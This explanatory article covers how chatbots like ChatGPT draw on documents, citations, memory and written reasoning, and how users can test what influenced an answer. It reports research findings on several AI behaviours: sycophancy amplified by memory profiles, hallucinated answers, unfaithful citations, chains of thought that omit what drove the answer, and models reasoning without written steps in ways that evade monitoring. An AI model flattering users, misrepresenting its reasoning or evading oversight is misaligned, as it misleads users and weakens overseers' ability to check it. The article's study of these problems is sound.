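A user can also combine the two by asking the model to quote every passage that bears on the question, then starting a new chat with only those quotes and the question. A similar procedure raised GPT-4o's scores by up to 4% on one long-input test that Du and colleagues ran. The tenant can also check whether clause 31 is among the quotes.

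### When the documents don't contain the answer

When the answer isn't in the documents, a model may make one up. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, measured how often 35 open-weight models do this. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts. Some questions asked about things that weren't in any of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer had to be made up.

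With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.2% of these questions and the median model to about 25%, even at each model's best settings. Longer inputs generally made this worse. Roig tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and none stayed below 10%. GLM 4.6 went from 7% at the shortest length to 70% at the longest.

Models that were good at finding facts still invented them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions whose answer was in a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones. In Roig's tests, raising the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, above zero reduced fabrication slightly more often than it increased it. Developers often set the temperature to zero to prevent fabrication.

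None of the 35 models came from OpenAI, so ChatGPT's rate could be quite different. Users can run a small version of the test themselves. Before relying on ChatGPT's answers about a lease, the tenant could ask it what the lease says about the roof terrace when the building doesn't have one.

### When a document contradicts the model's training

A document may also conflict with what the model learned in training, and it isn't always clear which the model should follow. If a lease requires 75 days' notice where most require 30 or 60, the model should tell the tenant 75. But if a web page gives the wrong dose for a common drug, the model should rely on what it learned in training.

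Researchers create such conflicts on purpose. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Researchers choose a fact that the model gets right without any document, such as the location of a famous landmark, change it in a passage and ask the model about it. They then count how many answers match the changed version and how many match the original. *MemoReason* (2026) uses pairs of documents built from the same template, one about real people or places and one about fictitious ones. Because the document structure and the logic of the question stay the same, any gap in accuracy should come from the model's familiarity with the names.

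Earlier experiments of this kind seemed to contradict each other. In a 2021 study, models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they followed the document 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in a passage, while the 2024 study used fluent passages that supported the false answer.

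*Task Matters* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2. On questions that called for trained knowledge, the model was right 89.2% of the time when no passage contradicted that knowledge, 71.8% when an implausible passage did, and 33.7% when a plausible one did. A well-written false document is therefore a serious risk even for a strong model, and web searches return many well-written pages.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open-weight models. On all but one set of questions, the models gave the document's answer more often than the one they had learned in training. Of the five, GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their trained answers most often. Most commonly, a model adopted the document's answer with no sign that it had detected a conflict.

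In other cases the conflict appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its explanation to the user. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they wrote for the user. Such a justification is incomplete by the standard set out earlier, because many readers would reconsider the answer if they knew that the model had learned a different one. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often overall. With every model, answers that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep the trained answer. Users who receive the document's version of a disputed fact are therefore the least likely to be warned about the conflict, although they need the warning most.

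Asking the model what it would have said without the document is a weak check. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a step like this and points out that the document is already in the context when the model replies, so the reply isn't really independent of it. Asking the original question in a new chat, with no document attached and memory switched off, gives a better comparison.

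### Whether the cited passage supports the claim

A cited passage may not support the claim, or it may support the claim without having influenced the answer. Readers can check for the first problem by opening the source, but detecting the second takes an experiment.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, suggests asking whether a source exists, supports the specific claim and is adequate for the user's situation. Chatbots without a search function, including early versions of ChatGPT, often invented titles and authors. Linking to a page the software has fetched prevents this, but the page may still not support the claim.

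In 2025, Wu and colleagues described SourceCheckup, a tool they built to check whether the sources cited in an answer support its medical statements. They reported that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval.

For tailored advice, the source also has to suit the person asking. A trial in healthy adults might support the claim that taking ibuprofen for a few days is safe, but still be the wrong source for someone with chronic kidney disease. Checking only whether the citation supports the claim would miss this.

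In a larger audit, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists took part. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. This category includes more than unsupported claims. The Sofia Globe, a news site, describes it as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The site also reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. The 31% figure doesn't represent any single product well, because Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while ChatGPT and the other two were each below 25%.

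The assistants seem to have been improving. ASIS International compares the October results with a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. In October the figure was 37%. Both studies are at least a year older than the current models.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies use their journalism while the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on media and digital services. Journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents a story, but they may have been strict about what counts as a significant problem.

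### ContextCite and the cause of an answer

A model given an encyclopedia page and asked for the capital of Germany will say Berlin, and may cite the page even if it didn't use it. Wallat and colleagues, who give a similar example, call a citation faithful only if the cited passage was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

A removal test can detect such an effect, but a 98-sentence article would need 98 separate removals, and the test misses any fact that appears twice. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by removing many randomly chosen sentences at once.

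ContextCite starts from an answer that the model has already written. It deletes a random selection of sentences, on average half of them, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write exactly the same answer. The model doesn't need to write anything new, because the software can read off the probability of each token in the existing answer. After a number of random deletions, ContextCite fits a simple formula to the results:

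log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here p is the probability of the answer. Each v is 1 if its sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed, and each w is that sentence's score. b is the value with every sentence removed. The logarithm on the left converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, to a scale with no limits, where adding effects makes more sense.

In one of the paper's examples, 32 deletions were enough to score all 98 sentences. Estimating 98 numbers from 32 measurements would normally be hopeless, but only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement. ContextCite takes advantage of this with a technique called LASSO, which chooses the scores that minimize

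(sum of squared errors) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₉₈|)

The second part penalizes nonzero scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A sentence gets a nonzero score only if that score improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so most sentences score exactly zero.

The lease example shows why random deletion helps with duplicates. Suppose a summary sheet repeats the rule about written consent. The model gives the same answer with a probability of 88% if it has at least one copy, and 12% if it has neither. On the logarithmic scale, these are 2 and −2. Without the penalty, the best-fitting formula has b = −1 and gives each copy a score of 2.

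| Clause 12 | Summary sheet | Probability of the answer | Logarithmic scale | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Kept | Deleted | 88% | 2 | 1 |
| Deleted | Kept | 88% | 2 | 1 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 12% | −2 | −1 |

An ordinary removal test would score both copies at zero. ContextCite gives both credit because some of its random selections leave out both. But its predictions are off by 1 in every row because the formula adds the effects of the two copies, and the second copy adds nothing.

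Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores' accuracy by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. They used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that needed several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried. One alternative ranked sentences by their cosine similarity to the answer, so a sentence that closely resembles an answer isn't necessarily the one that produced it.

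If the sentences scored as most influential don't support a statement, the model may have misread them. Llama-3-8B was better at answering questions, and at judging whether its own answers were correct, when it saw only the most influential sentences instead of the whole context. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

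ChatGPT's users can't run ContextCite as designed, because the app doesn't show how probable a given answer would be with a different context. In long answers, the method can also miss the influence of part of the context, because it leaves the earlier text of the answer in place when it scores a later statement. If that text has already repeated the rule from clause 12, deleting the clause may have little effect on what follows. The same problem would arise if a chain of thought quoted the clause and stayed in place during the test.

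Later methods aim to compute the scores with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, partly by substituting another model that runs faster. This saves time but is somewhat less accurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that raw attention weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite for one of their two models and badly for the other.

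### Citations that come after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations are unfaithful by design, even when they are correct, because the cited passages did not influence the answer. Other systems have the model write its citations along with the answer, and these may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

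Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. With Cohere's recommended prompt, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. The researchers suspected that it chose some citations by matching words. They collected phrases for which it had cited a source, most of them two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again.

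The same phrase appeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases. Command R+ then cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had previously classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't show where the answers came from, since Command R+ may have taken a fact from the original passage and then cited the altered document as well. But a bare phrase in a document on the right subject was often enough to get it cited, so a citation is weak evidence that the model relied on the passage.

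A user can get better evidence by editing the document. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information should either change the statement or make the model rely on something else. The tenant could change the notice period in a copy of the lease from 75 days to 47 and ask again in a new chat. An unusual number works best because the model is unlikely to guess it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* takes the same precaution, using two copies of a passage that differ only in one invented value.

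Editing a passage and deleting it can give different results. If the user deletes the encyclopedia page on Germany, the answer will still be Berlin, so it didn't depend on the page. If the user instead changes the capital on the page to Bonn, the answer may well become Bonn, because models often follow documents. The page could then override what the model learned in training. The two tests are more likely to agree on facts that the model can't have learned in training, such as the notice period in one tenant's lease.

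## Using ChatGPT's memory of the user

A tenant who uploads a lease knows what information ChatGPT is using. With memory switched on, ChatGPT also uses facts from earlier chats, some of which the tenant may have forgotten mentioning. This can make its answers more relevant without any effort from the tenant, but it also makes them harder to explain, because the tenant can't see all the information behind them.

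### From a list of notes to a profile

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. The model wrote them during conversations, usually when the user asked it to remember something, such as a trip to Singapore in July. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current system, compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated. In August, the list would still show the Singapore trip as upcoming.

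In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and picks out useful facts without being asked. At first it only supplemented the notes, but the June 2026 version can work without them. It keeps rewriting a summary of the user, so a planned trip is described as a past one after its date. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

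Users can read an overview of what ChatGPT remembers about them on a memory summary page, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which subjects to avoid. The overview can omit details that ChatGPT may still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete the original chat or file. OpenAI also notes that memory can shape the wording of a web search. Memory can therefore influence an answer by changing which pages the search returns, and the citations won't show this.

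OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current. In one of its examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both kinds of flash.

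Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for the three aims.

| Aim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT's saved notes in 2024 scored 41.5% for recall and 31.4% for preferences, according to The Decoder. Progress has been fast, but the current system still fails more than a quarter of the preference tests, so a vegetarian who asks for a week of dinners should still check that none of them contain meat.

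The scores also cover only part of what makes memory useful. OpenAI describes rewarding the model when it uses relevant context correctly. It doesn't describe testing whether ChatGPT leaves out a true, current fact when the answer would be better without it, except when the user has asked ChatGPT not to use that fact. Most of the independent research looks at whether models leave out such facts.

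### The Sources list

ChatGPT shows some of the memory behind its answers in a Sources list. OpenAI introduced the feature with GPT-5.5 Instant, a new default model that it began rolling out on May 5, 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails. Depending on the item, the user can open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

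At launch, OpenAI warned that the Sources list may not show every factor and promised to make it more comprehensive. VentureBeat pointed out that many businesses already log what their own software retrieves for a model, and that the Sources list is a separate record that may not match those logs. It advised businesses to decide in advance which record to trust when the two conflict, and not to treat Sources as a full audit.

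Even a complete list would show only that an old chat about a family quarrel contributed to a reply, not whether the chat made the reply more accurate, more flattering or just longer. Finding that out requires comparing the reply with one generated without the chat.

### Comparing answers with and without memory

ChatGPT's temporary chats make the removal test fairly easy. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and the "Unpersonalized" option excludes all three. It is best to use temporary chats for both halves of the comparison because they don't create memories, whereas an ordinary chat might store the test question and affect later runs.

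Suppose a woman has complained to ChatGPT about her sister for months and now asks, "Was I wrong to leave my sister's wedding early?" She asks this in ten personalized temporary chats and ten unpersonalized ones, with the same wording and model, and counts the replies in each group that suggest she did anything wrong.

If ChatGPT faults her in 3 of 10 replies with memory and 9 of 10 without it, the effect is −60 percentage points. A gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time if memory made no difference. If the counts were 4 and 9, the probability would be about 6%, and she would need more replies before concluding anything.

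A real difference can be justified. ChatGPT may have remembered that the sister asked her to leave, which is a good reason to change the verdict. She can find out which memory mattered by adding one remembered fact at a time to the unpersonalized question. Deleting facts is more awkward because copies may remain elsewhere and deletions can take time to have an effect. Pasting any custom instructions into the unpersonalized chats keeps the comparison from measuring their effect as well. OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the setting.

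Comparing only the main recommendation can miss other differences. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) made a similar comparison of 800 websites that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated in fresh chats with memory off, changing only the name and age in the request. Personal sites for older users were more likely to have photo galleries, men's sites used more blue, and online shops for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript. When 20 people then built sites with their own ChatGPT accounts, they mostly associated personalization with the content, not the design or code. ChatGPT can use the name on a user's account when chat history is on, so differences like these could appear in answers to people who never typed their name into a chat.

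### Profiles and agreement

The wedding question resembles the ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 38 students in the US used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Sometimes a model also received a student's full conversation history or a memory profile distilled from it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

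| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile did much more harm than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Context can also increase sycophancy when it contains nothing personal. Unrelated conversations made Llama 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more. The result for GPT-5.1 is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, although even without any context, that model found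 no fault with the user in 41% of its replies.

The students also rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Context made no overall difference to the ratings. The explanations moved towards a student's politics only when the model could infer those politics from the chats.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a test called PRISK to examine profiles and memories separately. PRISK gives a model a question alone, with a profile of ten attributes such as age, health and preferences, with retrieved memories, or with both. The memories are on a related subject but never contain the answer. The researchers scored replies from 13 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less distortion. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores and the average drop for all 13 models when they received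 both a profile and memories.

| What a high score means | Question only | Profile | Memories | Both | Average drop, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant personal details | 100 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 | 45.9 |
| Includes the options useful to this user | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Doesn't lean towards the user's views | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 | 61.7 |

OpenAI's models were among the best at leaving out irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 15.6 with both kinds of information. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the other two measures, mainly because of the profile. To check that the profile's content caused the slant, Wang and colleagues reversed the user's stated preference and asked again. About 95% of the replies switched to the opposite side.

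Some of the drop may be harmless, or even what the user wanted. A reply that recommends only the two options that suit someone best loses points for leaving out other useful ones. The sycophancy score compares each reply with a general answer, so it may also penalize ordinary tailoring. Wang and colleagues accept that whether such changes are harmful depends on the task. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on math and general knowledge questions by up to 4.3%, which is harder to excuse because the answers are the same for everyone.

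### What gets lost when software extracts memories

A profile or a set of notes leaves out most of the conversation, including the model's own replies. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that this can turn a mistake that the model has already corrected into a fact about the user. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and stored them in three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Then they asked a model the question that the misconception was about. Their measure of sycophancy covers only questions that the model gets right with no context:

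sycophancy = questions switched to the user's wrong answer / questions first answered correctly

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's memories, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 memories and 47 tokens per moral question. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched only 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with memories, presumably because models are harder to sway where they have firm knowledge.

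The researchers then varied the simulated conversations to find the cause. When the assistant criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate barely fell, from 43.7% to 42.1%, because Mem0 mostly stores what the user said. Zep stores more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Models given the whole conversation also switched more often under a prompt meant for memories (21.4%) than under a minimal prompt (12.6%).

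The systems in the study aren't ChatGPT's, and a summary that keeps both sides of a conversation may do better. The study still suggests two simple precautions. If ChatGPT talks a user out of a mistaken belief, the user can say explicitly that they have changed their mind, in case the memory process records only the user's words. The user can also check the memory summary for beliefs that appear without the correction that followed.

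### Memory where it isn't needed

If a person who often chats about cooking asks for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, the two standard ways of loading a web page, the answer shouldn't mention cooking. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test items, some of which test cases like this. Others check for sycophancy, or for repetition, where different questions about one interest get much the same reply. Across six models and four ways of adding memory, overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without.

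Simple retrieval did the least damage, while more elaborate systems that summarize users or model their personality tended to do more. Hu and colleagues found that the systems returned memories even when none were related to the question. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question, though attention is an uncertain guide to how much the memories influenced the answer.

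According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response. That should help with the HTTP question, but may not when a question touches on one of the user's interests without being about the user. On such questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.6 without memory to between 36.6 and 59.0 with it. The memories were similar in meaning to the question, so a filter based on similarity would let them through. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may ignore such memories more reliably.

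### Five days of relationship advice

All of these experiments measure replies, and most use another language model to grade them. Google DeepMind instead ran a randomized trial of how personalization affects people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot was given no information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's received a description based on a long survey that all participants had filled in beforehand.

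Most of the changes came with repeated use and were about the same in every group. People felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each daily session, on a scale where the average was around 4.2. They also found it more competent and more useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Personalization didn't speed up any of these changes, although participants clearly noticed it. It also didn't significantly affect how creepy they found the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from that of thinking about relationships for five days.

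Personalization did affect a few things, mostly in only one of the two personalized groups:

- Disclosure: the number of personal details that people revealed grew by about 0.16 per session without personalization and 0.25 with memory. People in the memory group didn't report sharing more than the others, so they may not have noticed.
- Asking other people: after the trial, the group with survey profiles was more comfortable than the unpersonalized group about taking problems to an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking other people had fallen in the memory and unpersonalized groups.
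- Following advice: both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. The survey group caught up over the following days.

The instruction to personalize may have put people off and affected the result on advice, since the memory group's chatbot had that instruction but no memories on the first day. Jain and colleagues had a similar suspicion about sycophancy. The findings on disclosure and advice are also exploratory. The researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance.

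### Teaching a model when to leave memory out

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider, before answering, whether it needs the user's profile and memories. Wang and colleagues tried this and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score for including useful options rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, well below the 86.5 it scored without any personal information. Evidently, a model can stop mentioning a fact about the user while the fact still affects what it recommends.

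Changing what the software stores worked better against sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with summaries of both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and recall of facts improved slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. However, their version can't update old summaries, so they expect it to get worse as contradictory claims build up. Hu and colleagues tried filtering or compressing memories after retrieval. The methods that reduced overuse of memories most, by up to 20%, often made the model worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%.

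Another approach is to learn from users when they want their memories used. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with the person's memories and one without. People preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%, and otherwise had no preference. When the model was instructed to use personal context whenever possible, people preferred the answer with memory less often than the one without it (34.6% to 49.3%). When it was instructed to use memory only where that would meaningfully improve the answer, they preferred the answer with memory slightly more often (43.3% to 40.6%). The researchers picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

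Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than participants did. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, participants chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 81.1% for a widely available reward model. A reward model scores answers so that training can push a model towards the higher-scoring ones. Training an assistant with a judge like these would teach it to overuse memory.

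The researchers therefore built a reward model from the participants' judgments. A language model first read some of these judgments and proposed features that might explain them, such as how relevant the memories were. In one run this produced 12 features, which go into a formula:

P(user prefers the answer with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x measures how the two answers compare on one feature, each w is the weight training gives that feature, and b is a constant. The formula picked the answer that people clearly preferred 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best language-model judge and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. There isn't much room to do better, because when ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they stuck to their clear preferences only 73.9% of the time.

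The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, which people liked but which have nothing to do with memory. People also preferred answers that used relevant memories and made well-founded assumptions about the user, and they disliked unwarranted assumptions. With only the memory-related features, accuracy was 62.5%.

The researchers haven't yet used the formula to train an assistant. Doing so might reduce needless personal references, but it could leave sycophancy unchanged or make it worse, because the formula predicts what people like, and Kirk and colleagues found that this can include flattery.

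## Getting the model to write out its reasoning

The woman who asked about her sister's wedding could collect twenty replies to measure how memory affected the verdict, but most people would rather have the model write out how it reached its answer. They can ask for steps before the answer, or choose a reasoning model, which writes steps without being asked. They can also ask for an explanation afterwards, split the question into parts, or have the model write a program for a computer to run. Each option gives a different kind of evidence about where the answer came from.

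### "Let's think step by step"

Examples given to a language model usually pair a question with an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps between the two. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B model got the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The gains appeared only in sufficiently large models. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar, earlier technique called "scratchpads", intermediate computations that researchers used mainly for problems about computer programs.

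Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 10% to 40%, according to *BRAID* (2025).

The phrase matters much less today. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers now train models on so many worked solutions that the models write out steps without being asked. For reasoning models, OpenAI advises stating the goal, constraints and output format, but not prescribing every step.

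The order of the reply can still matter when a model answers without hidden reasoning. The considerations can affect the recommendation if the user asks for them first. If the recommendation comes first, the rest of the reply is an after-the-fact explanation.

### Written steps as scratch memory

A model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. This limits how many dependent steps it can complete before choosing a token. Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit because the next pass can start from the first layer with those results already in the context. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes written steps as extending the computation beyond the model's layers.

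Suppose two tenants split a rent of $1,150 a month equally. The rent goes up by 4% after six months, and they want to know what each will pay over the year.

| What the model writes | Earlier results it needs |
|---|---|
| First six months: 6 × 1,150 = 6,900 | None |
| New rent: 1,150 × 1.04 = 1,196 | None |
| Last six months: 6 × 1,196 = 7,176 | 1,196 |
| Whole year: 6,900 + 7,176 = 14,076 | 6,900 and 7,176 |
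| Each tenant: 14,076 / 2 = 7,038 | 14,076 |

To answer directly, the model would have to do all of this before writing the first digit of 7,038. If it writes out the steps, each pass only has to do a small part of one line.

Mistakes also carry forward. If the model writes 1,186 for the new rent and does everything else correctly, it ends up with 7,008. A reader can find the mistake in the second line, but couldn't find it from the final answer alone. If each line is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five will be right about 90% of the time.

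A step test is needed to find out whether a model used its written steps to reach its answer or already had the answer before writing them.

### Where written reasoning helps

Writing out steps helps most when a problem has parts that build on each other. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of over 100 papers and 20 datasets in which, on tasks without that structure, models often did about as well by answering directly. On some tasks, writing out steps substantially reduced accuracy. *Opening the Black Box* suggests that steps can lead a model to overcomplicate a problem it could have solved by intuition.

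Results also depend on the model. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, a prompt asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty. At the same level, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because the reasoning used up space they needed for the answer, which had to be in JSON, a strict data format. The share of Mistral-7B's answers in valid JSON fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Users who need a fixed format can leave room for both the reasoning and the answer, or ask for the formatted answer in a second message.

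The strongest models rely less and less on written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a math problem models can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the weakening of properties like this reliance on written steps as a problem for overseeing AI.

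This is a problem for ordinary users too. A model that can do 40 minutes of competition math without writing anything down doesn't need written steps to answer the rent question, and it probably doesn't need them for most questions about leases or painkillers. Any chain of thought it writes for these questions may be optional.

OpenAI researchers studied why the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra write out less of their reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that they pointed to design choices, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as the models' growing ability. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to check, but it costs more to run.

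### How training produces long chains of thought

Prompting only brings out reasoning that a model can already do, while reasoning models are trained to reason better. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) gives DeepSeek R1 and QwQ as examples of this shift towards training, and OpenAI's o1 came before both.

In the simplest version, the model gets a problem whose answer software can check. It makes several attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought and an answer. The software gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. Over many problems this raises

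expected reward = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain) × R(answer)

The sum runs over all possible chains and answers, and R is the reward.

The model learns to write at length without being told to. It tends to be right more often when it checks a result or abandons a bad approach, so training reinforces those habits, which make its reasoning longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when stuck. o1 solved 74% of problems on a demanding high school math exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think.

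People comparing anonymous answers preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, by a wide margin for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

R depends only on the answer, so the model gets no extra reward for writing a chain that accurately describes how it reached that answer. Four invented attempts at the rent question show the consequence.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
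|---|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 7,038 | 1 | +0.5 |
| New rent given as 1,186, with the later steps based on it | 7,038 | 1 | +0.5 |
| New rent given as 1,186, with the later steps based on it | 7,008 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All steps correct, but no split between the tenants | 14,076 | 0 | −0.5 |

The steps in the second attempt lead to 7,008, so they can't have produced 7,038. Training still reinforces that attempt just as much as the first.

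Such attempts should be rare on hard problems, because a model that needs its written steps to reach the answer will usually fail when they are wrong. Training therefore favors useful steps, but these can still leave out something that influenced the answer. If a remark like "I always take it" pushes the model towards an answer that earns the reward, mentioning the remark earns no extra reward.

This reward also does nothing to keep the chain readable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention an OpenAI report that printed plain-language translations next to its agents' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. The reward may also be faulty, for instance when a grader gives points for the wrong thing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) links such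 faults to chains of thought that are harder to monitor.

Rewarding the model for good-looking reasoning could teach it to write what graders like. When OpenAI released o1, it said it would not train user preferences or its own policies into the chain of thought, so that the chain could show the model's actual reasoning.

### What ChatGPT shows its users

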